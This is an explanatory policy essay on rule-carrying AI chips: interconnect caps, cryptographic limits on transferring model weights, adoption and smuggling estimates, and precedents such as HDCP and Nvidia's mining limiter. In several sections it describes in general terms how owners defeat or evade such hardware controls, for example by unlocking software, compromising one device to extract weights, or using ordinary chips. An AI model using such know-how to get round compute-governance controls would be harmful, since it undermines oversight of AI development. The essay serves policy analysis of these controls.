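An adjustable cap limits how many chips can link together, and nobody can change the limit without permission from a regulator or another trusted body. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. The chips also check the cap periodically and cut back their links if it has fallen. With a cap of 1,000, the customer could use its 4,000 chips in four separate groups of 1,000 until the regulator approved the training run and raised the cap.

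The cap has to apply to the whole cluster. Chips often combine their results by passing them around a ring, in which each chip deals with only two neighbours, so a limit on direct contacts would allow a ring of any size. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure that covers the whole cluster, using the guarantee processor, the small processor that checks what enters and leaves a chip:

1. Before the job starts, the operator declares which chips will send data to which.
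2. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority to approve its list of recipients. If the authority agrees, it sends a certificate and the recipients' public keys.
3. Each guarantee processor creates a random session key and sends it to the approved recipients, encrypted with their public keys.
4. The recipients use the session key to read the data that follows.

A chip that isn't on the list receives only scrambled data. In a version without an outside authority, each processor looks up the keys in a table, typically supplied by the manufacturer. This lookup alone would exclude every chip missing from the table.

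This procedure could also spread to network switches. Some switches speed up training by doing calculations on the data that passes through them, which they can't do if the data is encrypted. Petrie and Aarne conclude that the scheme would have to include these switches. Switches that only forward data could stay as they are.

### What the limits cost ordinary clusters

When a chip breaks in an ordinary cluster, a technician swaps in a new one. In a fixed set, the remaining chips would reject the replacement. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open question.

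The manufacturer could put spare chips in each pod, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for sealed enclosures that hold several chips. They expect this to be easier where all the chips connect through a central hub, as in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, than in the grid that links Google's TPUs, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others. An adjustable cap makes repairs easier because a new chip can prove its identity, but the owner may have to wait for the authority's approval before restarting a job that costs thousands of dollars an hour.

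Data centres also differ in their network layouts and buy equipment from several suppliers. Management software can show an operator the whole cluster, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that it can enforce a limit against an owner who wants to tamper with it. Individual devices, by contrast, lack information about the whole cluster. A switch, for example, has information only about the devices directly connected to it.

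Encryption partly solves this, because a chip doesn't need information about the cluster's layout if unapproved chips can't read its data. The H100 can already encrypt traffic on its connection to the rest of the server, though not on its fastest links to other chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything on the server connection takes about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. AI developers also have a reason to want encrypted links, which would stop a thief from copying a model as it travels between chips. The hardware for refusing other chips may therefore arrive for commercial reasons, even if nobody uses it to enforce a rule.

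Training methods that exchange data only occasionally would weaken both designs. O'Gara and colleagues also note that a few compromised chips might be enough to connect clusters meant to be separate. With some other mechanisms, an attacker would have to compromise every chip in the cluster.

### A cluster with no rule-carrying chips

The table shows what happens when rule-carrying chips refuse to link with any others.

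| Chips in the cluster | A forbidden training run | A permitted training run |
|---|---|---|
| All carry the rule | The chips refuse it | Runs |
| Some carry the rule | Can't run as a single job | Can't run as a single job |
| None carry the rule | Runs | Runs |

The owner of a cluster in the last row loses nothing, because none of its chips ever needed a rule-carrying one.

The refusal can even discourage owners from adopting the rule. Suppose a neocloud has 3,000 ordinary chips and needs 1,000 more for the 4,000-chip job. If it buys chips that carry the rule, they won't link to the ones it has. It can either replace all 3,000 or look for another 1,000 ordinary chips. Adding ordinary chips is cheaper and also lets it accept work the rule forbids. An owner whose chips mostly carry the rule would have the opposite incentive. But operators usually build a training cluster from a single model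 of chip, so few would mind being unable to mix the two kinds.

Aarne and Petrie accept that an actor willing to break the rules openly could move its AI development to ordinary chips. They therefore see limited value in enforcing safety rules on only some data centres, compared with using the same hardware to verify what those data centres do.

An earlier proposal avoided the problem by requiring all powerful hardware to carry the rule. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) called for "provably compliant hardware", such as a GPU that runs only programs that come with a mathematical proof that they meet a formal specification. The program's author, probably with the help of AI, would have to find the proof, and the chip would only have to check it, which is far easier. The paper cites a proof checker just 300 lines long.

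It is much harder to write a specification for "safe" and to produce a useful AI program that provably meets it. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that such programs would generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify easily. A chip that required such a proof would therefore refuse nearly all current AI work, unless somebody first converted the models into a different kind of program.

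They proposed spreading the hardware through a global industry standard and a legal duty, rather than relying on owners to want it. The duty would require "all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware" to run only programs with the required proof. They argued that malicious users then couldn't misuse even an openly published AI system in ways the hardware's specification ruled out. This assumes that every machine capable of running the system has the check. If one country's chips lacked it, anyone with access to those chips could run the system without restriction.

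### A rule that stays with the model

Chips that carry a rule would put more pressure on owners of other chips if they withheld something those owners couldn't easily replace, such as the best AI models. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their FlexHEG mechanism could do this by blocking the transfer of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute to a device without the mechanism.

With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the rule could work like this:

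1. The guarantee processors count the compute that goes into the model.
2. Once the count passes the threshold, the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) can leave the chips only in encrypted form.
3. A device that is to receive the weights sends an attestation that it has the mechanism and the current rules.
4. The sender encrypts the weights with that device's public key, so no other device can read them.
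5. The receiving device applies the same rule to any copy it passes on.

The last step makes the rule resemble the GPL, whose conditions follow the code from user to user, except that the hardware would enforce the rule without lawsuits.

Aarne and Petrie describe the result as "a kind of logical wall" around approved devices. A developer could let a foreign government run a model privately on the government's own approved chips, and couldn't take the model back afterward. The government still couldn't copy the weights elsewhere or remove the model's safeguards. States that wanted the best models on these terms would have a reason to buy rule-carrying chips.

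The rule would put little pressure on people who only want answers from a model, because it doesn't block answers and anyone could still pay to use the model over the internet. It would affect those who want to run the model themselves, such as a bank that won't send its data to another company, or a cloud provider that hosts models for its customers. A provider whose chips couldn't receive the leading models would lose some of its hosting business.

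The developers of those models would have to accept the rule first. If only a tenth of the compute available for hosting carried the rule, a developer that trained on rule-carrying chips could not host its model on the other nine-tenths. It might prefer to train on ordinary chips and send the model wherever it liked. Developers have a reason to use encrypted hardware because it protects models from theft, but they can have that protection and still choose who receives the model. So the first developers would probably need a government order or an agreement with their rivals to accept the rule.

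The wall would also be fragile. Training a large model against the rules requires compromising many chips, but Aarne and Petrie warn that compromising one device may be enough to extract a finished model. Any ordinary chip with enough memory could then run it.

Models below the threshold could leave freely, and their new owners could train them further or combine them. Petrie and colleagues think this is somewhat unlikely to improve the models more than a tenfold increase in compute would. They therefore recommend setting the threshold conservatively. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would leave that margin if the aim were to keep the capabilities of a 10²⁶ FLOP model inside the wall.

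### How copy protection reached televisions

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which protects films as they travel from a player to a display, is a useful precedent. Intel published the first version in 2000. Before the player sends a film, the two devices exchange identity numbers and use their secret keys to calculate a shared value. A display without valid keys can't calculate this value, so it can't decode the picture. The player also checks a list of devices whose keys are no longer valid, and new discs can carry an updated list.

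Television makers gained nothing directly from a display that might refuse to show a picture, but they adopted HDCP because film studios controlled what their customers wanted to watch. From 2005, a television needed HDCP on its digital input to carry the European industry's "HD ready" label. Blu-ray discs went on sale the next year, and the licence for their copy protection required players to protect their digital outputs with HDCP or another approved method. HDCP soon became standard in new high-definition televisions. Including it cost little, and a set without it couldn't show a Blu-ray film over a digital cable.

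Older equipment slowed the change. Many early high-definition televisions had only analogue inputs, so players kept analogue outputs, which HDCP doesn't protect. The Blu-ray licence limited those outputs to standard definition on players made after 2010 and banned them on players made after 2013. When studios began to release films in 4K, a higher resolution, they required a newer version of HDCP, and some early 4K televisions couldn't show the films.

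Researchers warned in 2001 that the design of the first version of HDCP was vulnerable. In September 2010 somebody published its master key, and Intel confirmed that the key was genuine. Manufacturers kept installing HDCP after the leak because their licences still required it and American law prohibits trade in devices that bypass copy protection.

HDCP became nearly universal, yet it did little to stop piracy. Pirates could copy a film from the disc instead of the cable, and a single good copy could supply everyone. Manufacturers adopted the system because their ordinary customers wanted the discs they had bought to play.

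Rule-carrying chips could spread in the same way without preventing much forbidden work. Most cloud providers might buy them to host the leading models, but a customer planning a forbidden training run could still rent ordinary chips from someone else.

The studios were also in a stronger position than AI developers are. They controlled nearly all the popular films, and a television that couldn't show them was hard to sell. An AI chip outside the scheme can still train models, and it can run simulations and any published model.

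### The effect of open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), estimate that the best of these open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Even if the transfer rule kept every closed model off ordinary chips, the owner of such chips could still run a model roughly as good as the best one from four months earlier. That lag might hardly matter to a bank that uses AI to summarise documents, but it probably would to a security company whose opponents have the newest models.

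A hypothetical neocloud rents out 10,000 H100s at $3 an hour, which brings in about $263 million a year if they are always busy. Half of the chips host AI models, and customers pay 20% more for the newest closed models. Access to those models is worth about $26 million a year. Replacing all the chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, so the neocloud wouldn't replace them for that access alone.

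If the neocloud were buying new chips anyway, it would compare the $26 million with the cost of the mechanism. If the mechanism used 3% of the chips' computing power, it would cost about $8 million a year, and the neocloud would choose the rule-carrying chips. But if open-weight models were so good that customers paid only 5% more for closed ones, access would be worth less than $7 million, and the neocloud would choose ordinary chips. Even a small improvement in open-weight models could therefore stop the rule from spreading.

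The transfer rule would also affect open-weight developers, because publishing a model means letting any device download it. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. With a threshold of 10²⁵, Meta couldn't have trained that model on rule-carrying chips and then published it. The rule would have allowed the publication of DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer that wanted to publish a model above the threshold would have to train it on ordinary chips, and the published model would then make ordinary chips more useful to everyone else. A higher threshold would push fewer of these developers to ordinary chips, but it would also let more good models reach those chips.

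The pressure would be much stronger if open-weight developers couldn't find enough ordinary chips. If frontier training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a 1.7-fold difference in compute. A two-year lag would correspond to a 25-fold difference, and owners of ordinary chips would then be missing a great deal. But the lag would grow that much only if most of the compute suitable for large training runs already carried the rule.

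Nobody can withdraw the models that developers have already published. Petrie and colleagues also concede that a state that can make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by making chips without the mechanism. If one strong developer in such a state kept publishing its models, owners of ordinary chips everywhere could use them.

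## How many chips would carry the rule, and for how long

A customer with a forbidden job needs only enough ordinary chips for that one job, and every chip now in service is ordinary. As supporters of rule-carrying chips can point out, the installed base is growing so fast that today's chips will soon be a small share of it, but a small share of a very large total can still be a great deal of compute.

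### A simple model of adoption

Count the installed base at the start as 1, with no rule-carrying chips in it. Suppose it grows by a factor g every year, owners never retire a chip, and a share a of the new compute carries the rule. After t years the base has grown to gᵗ. Of that, gᵗ − 1 is new, and a(gᵗ − 1) carries the rule. The share without the rule is therefore:

1 − a + a × g⁻ᵗ

If installed compute grows 2.3-fold a year (g = 2.3), it grows 12.2-fold in three years. If all the compute added in that time carries the rule (a = 1), the original chips, which lack it, end up as 8% of the total. If 80% of the added compute carries the rule, 27% of the total lacks it.

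Ordinary compute would fall from 100% to 27% of the base, but the base would be 12.2 times as large. A forbidden customer would therefore have 3.2 times as much ordinary compute to choose from as before the rule began.

The amount of compute without the rule is 1 + (1 − a)(gᵗ − 1), measured relative to the original base. The 1 represents the original chips, all of which remain. The second term represents new chips without the rule, which keep accumulating unless all new compute carries it. About 91% of new compute would have to carry the rule to keep the amount without it below twice the original base after three years.

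A developer deciding whether it can afford to host its models only on rule-carrying chips needs to know what share of chips carry the rule. Whether a forbidden job can still run depends on the total number of chips without the rule, rather than their share.

### How fast the installed base grows

A growth factor of 2.3 is cautious. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a range of 2.7 to 4.1 for Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3, used earlier. Growth seems to have slowed since that estimate. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put the increase in compute capacity over a year at 2.6-fold. Epoch AI also reports that the compute companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. That last figure covers only new chips, but if it held for long enough, the whole base would end up growing at the same rate.

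The table shows the position after three years.

| Growth a year | Share without the rule, full adoption | Share without the rule, 80% adoption | Amount without the rule, 80% adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 8% | 27% | 3.2 times the original base |
| 2.6-fold | 6% | 25% | 4.3 times |
| 3.3-fold | 3% | 22% | 8 times |

Faster growth makes the original chips matter less but also adds more new ordinary ones, so ordinary chips become a smaller share of the total even as their amount rises. At 80% adoption, that share never drops below 20%.

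Growth may also slow further. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected the base to grow two- to threefold in 2026 but said rapid growth in spending was not guaranteed after that, because spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, 30% of compute would still lack the rule after three years of full adoption.

Retiring old chips helps only to a limited extent. Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. If owners scrapped half of the original chips within three years, the share without the rule would fall from 8% to about 4%, assuming 2.3-fold annual growth and full adoption. With 80% adoption, the amount without the rule would fall only from 3.2 times the original base to 2.7 times, and scrapping every original chip would still leave 2.2 times. A hyperscaler may also sell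 its old chips, which keeps them in the installed base, and buyers may want them because they don't refuse anything.

### When the first rule-carrying chips could arrive

The three years in the model start when rule-carrying chips go on sale. Until then, all growth consists of ordinary chips.

Ansari reports that Aarne and colleagues expected development to take 18 months to four years, and allowed another four years for the chips to become widespread enough. That second period is consistent with the model, in which less than 4% of compute lacks the rule after four years of full adoption.

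The development time is a bigger problem. At 2.3-fold annual growth, the stock of ordinary chips would be 3.5 times its present size after 18 months and 28 times after four years, though growth rates are unreliable that far ahead. Delaying the rule would not change the share of chips carrying it a given time after it started, but that share would be of a much larger total. Ansari worries that chip production may spread beyond a few companies by the time the mechanisms are developed, in which case full adoption will need many more companies to agree.

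The notes to a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues against building superintelligent AI, put the relevant development time at two to five years. That estimate is for hardware meant to withstand a state that would cheat secretly but would face serious consequences if caught. According to the notes, less secure options might take only months, and there had been no significant progress in the year or more since Aarne and colleagues published their figures in 2024.

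Updating existing chips, as Petrie's firmware licences would, could shorten the wait. Scher and Thiergart expected that engineers could design and test one version of an add-on security processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. The treaty notes allow one to two years for such a retrofit, if someone already tracks the chips.

Suppose 80% of new compute carries the rule and owners also update three-quarters of the original chips to carry it. At 2.3-fold annual growth, 22% of compute would lack the rule after one year, compared with 55% without the updates. After three years, the shares would be 20% and 27%, because the original chips would make up less of the total. Updates are therefore most useful early on. But the chips left without updates are unlikely to be a random sample, since anyone planning forbidden work has the strongest reason not to update.

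Existing tools cover far less than three-quarters of chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers perhaps 1 or 2% of the company's installed chips. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* describes the program as read-only, so it cannot make those chips refuse work.

### Which new chips would lack the rule

The adoption share depends on which companies take part and which of their chips the rule covers. The table uses the suppliers' shares given earlier for late 2025 and 2.3-fold growth. Its first row comes from Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

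| New chips that carry the rule | Share of new compute | Share without the rule after three years | Amount without it, compared with the original base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only chips used outside the United States | At most 28% | 74% | 9 times |
| Nvidia's | 65.5% | 40% | 4.9 times |
| Nvidia's and Google's | 87.5% | 20% | 2.4 times |
| All American designers' | 97% | 11% | 1.3 times |

As the first row shows, the American bills that concentrate on exported chips would leave out nearly three-quarters of the compute if they were used to enforce a worldwide limit on training. They may still work well for their own purpose, which is to keep compute from certain foreign customers.

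Google's chips also matter more than they used to. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with compute equal to 2 million H100s. That was twice the compute shipped in the second quarter and a tenth of all the compute the industry had sold by the end of 2025. A rule that binds chip buyers does little to restrict Google, because it designs its own chips. For the rule to cover them, Google would have to choose to build in a mechanism that restricts its own use, or a government would have to require one and check the design.

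Chinese chips are a smaller part of the supply but harder to bring under an American rule. Epoch AI reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least on paper. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

Forecasts of Huawei's output depend heavily on which part of the chip one counts. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's AI processors, it could make tens of millions of processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) a year. But a die also needs high-bandwidth memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten count only three companies that make it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

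Memory supply makes Huawei's outlook much less impressive. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would widen from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two ratios puts Huawei's output of computing power at about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly estimates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

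That is hard to reconcile with Huawei's 3% share of new supply in late 2025, nearly a twentieth of Nvidia's, so the exact level is uncertain. On either estimate, though, American designers who left the rule out of their chips would add far more ordinary compute than Huawei could.

### Smuggled chips

None of the chips already smuggled into China would carry the rule. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press reports of chips that left legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles. Combining the two gives about 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

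Epoch AI compares its estimate with one by the think tank CNAS and one by an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk. All figures are in H100 equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total to the end of 2025 | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

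The estimates overlap, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled part of its method on CNAS's work. Most of the uncertainty comes from undetected cases. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of the diverted compute.

Public allegations cover about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, the US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro and press reports about missing chips at Megaspeed. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, so one acquittal could change the total substantially.

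Other records suggest the problem is real even if those cases turn out to be smaller than alleged. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), which traces illicit networks, says its findings almost certainly understate the volume because it used six months of government records and counted only chips named explicitly in documents.

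Unlike a rule on sales, a rule built into a chip would still apply after the chip was smuggled to Shenzhen, as long as its mechanism held. The chip would refuse forbidden work there, so smuggling it would gain the buyer little. But a smuggler could also ship ordinary chips that another owner had bought before the rule took effect or from a designer it didn't cover. This wouldn't change the number of ordinary chips, but it would move them to the people most likely to misuse them.

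### What the remaining chips could do

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 13 times the compute that Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. At the recent growth rate of 5-fold a year, frontier runs would have reached that size within two years. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, such a run would need about 145,000 H100s for 100 days. The table compares this with several stocks of ordinary chips. The figure for Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The figure for Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, follows from Epoch AI's estimate that the Huawei site has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

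| Ordinary chips | H100 equivalents | Runs of that size at once |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 | 0.6 |
| Smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 4.6 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.2 million | 8 |
| All chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 140 |
| Left after three years of 80% adoption, from that base | 65 million | 450 |

These are upper limits, because they assume the chips are available and well connected. Smuggled chips are scattered, and one Chinese vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Still, Horinger alone could complete the run in about six months if its chips performed as well in practice as they do on paper. A rival supplier with a tiny share of the world market could therefore provide enough computing power for one forbidden run.

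A rule that covers only the largest runs of the day gets easier to enforce over time. After three more years of 5-fold annual growth, a leading run would need the equivalent of 18 million H100s for 100 days. With full adoption, the 20 million original chips could barely manage one such run, even if all their owners worked together. With 80% adoption, three or four such runs would be possible.

If the rule is meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, algorithmic progress will make it less effective. As developers find better model designs, training methods and data, they need less compute to get the same ability. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a rule's compute threshold has to fall over time to keep covering the same danger, though they give no rate.

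The rate makes a large difference. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a run that takes 145,000 H100s today would take 18,000 after three years. If it fell by two-thirds every year, the run would take 5,400, not many more than the customer in the running example wanted. The original chips alone could support thousands of such runs, so even full adoption of the rule would hardly matter.

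Smaller runs are also easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents if somebody actively conceals them. They note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner, and think further work could trace many of the rest. That would still leave about a million unaccounted for. To guard against hidden clusters, the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025 and would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

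### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

All these figures assume that a chip carrying the rule keeps refusing for as long as someone owns it. The best-known large-scale test of that assumption was not encouraging.

In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run it at about half speed. Nvidia hoped miners would leave the cards to gamers. A month later, it accidentally published software that removed the limit in some cases. In May it released a revised limit and extended it to newly made versions of other cards. Outside programmers recovered part of the lost speed within months. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Ethereum stopped using miners that September.

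The limit had lasted about 15 months from its first announcement. It had weaknesses that an operating licence for AI chips could avoid, such as the need to recognise a type of work. Anyone could also buy a card in a shop and experiment on it at home. But miners wanted a modest profit from each card, while a company or state that wanted a forbidden AI model could spend far more on defeating the control.

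Designers should be most concerned that a single piece of free software worked on so many cards at once. If someone instead had to spend a day on each chip, a hundred specialists working 250 days a year would need almost six years to unlock 145,000 chips, but only 54 working days to unlock 5,400. A mechanism that takes this much work to defeat could therefore protect against large runs for years, but against small ones for only a couple of months.

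Suppose, in the adoption model, that every new chip carries the rule but owners learn to defeat each chip's mechanism d years after its sale. Chips older than d years then no longer refuse, and they make up a share g⁻ᵈ of total compute. At 2.3-fold annual growth, a mechanism that lasts three years would leave 8% of compute outside the rule. One that lasts 15 months, like the mining limit, would leave 35%. Keeping the shares this low requires manufacturers to keep releasing new designs that attackers must learn to defeat from scratch. If one method worked on every generation, all the chips could stop refusing at once.

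### What a stronger enclosure would have to prove

In 2025, several academic groups showed that people with physical access to a server, such as its owner, could defeat the protected areas of current processors at modest cost, including some that Nvidia's protected GPUs rely on. Scher and Thiergart had already warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and the treaty notes cite the limited security of today's chips as the reason to use inspectors at data centres instead.

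The secure enclosure in the FlexHEG design is an attempt to do better. To show that it does, its makers would first have to give finished samples to independent attackers with a state's budget and enough time, and let them open as many as they liked. Surviving one attack would prove little, because attackers learn from every sample they ruin. The more important test would be whether breaking one chip helped attackers break the next. To pass it, no two chips could share a secret useful to an attacker.

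The enclosure must also avoid false alarms, since one set off by heat, vibration or a careless technician could destroy an honest owner's working chip. One false alarm per thousand chips a year would destroy four of the 4,000 chips in the running example each year, a loss of $120,000 at $30,000 each. An owner could probably accept that loss. But to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a thousand, a manufacturer would need to run about 3,000 chips for a year without a false alarm. Tests would also have to cover transport, storage and repairs, and last long enough to show how the sensors age, since owners keep chips for several years.

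Ansari thinks the hardware should be tamper-evident rather than completely tamper-resistant, so that an owner who breaks it can't hide the fact. International nuclear inspectors rely on seals in much the same way. Designers could probably meet this standard sooner than complete resistance. The tests would then have to show that even a skilled attacker couldn't restore a broken enclosure well enough to fool an inspector.

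A seal helps, however, only if someone is allowed into the building to inspect it and can punish the owner if it is broken. A government or a treaty body might have those powers, but a cloud provider that refuses forbidden work on its own chips has no right to inspect anyone else's.
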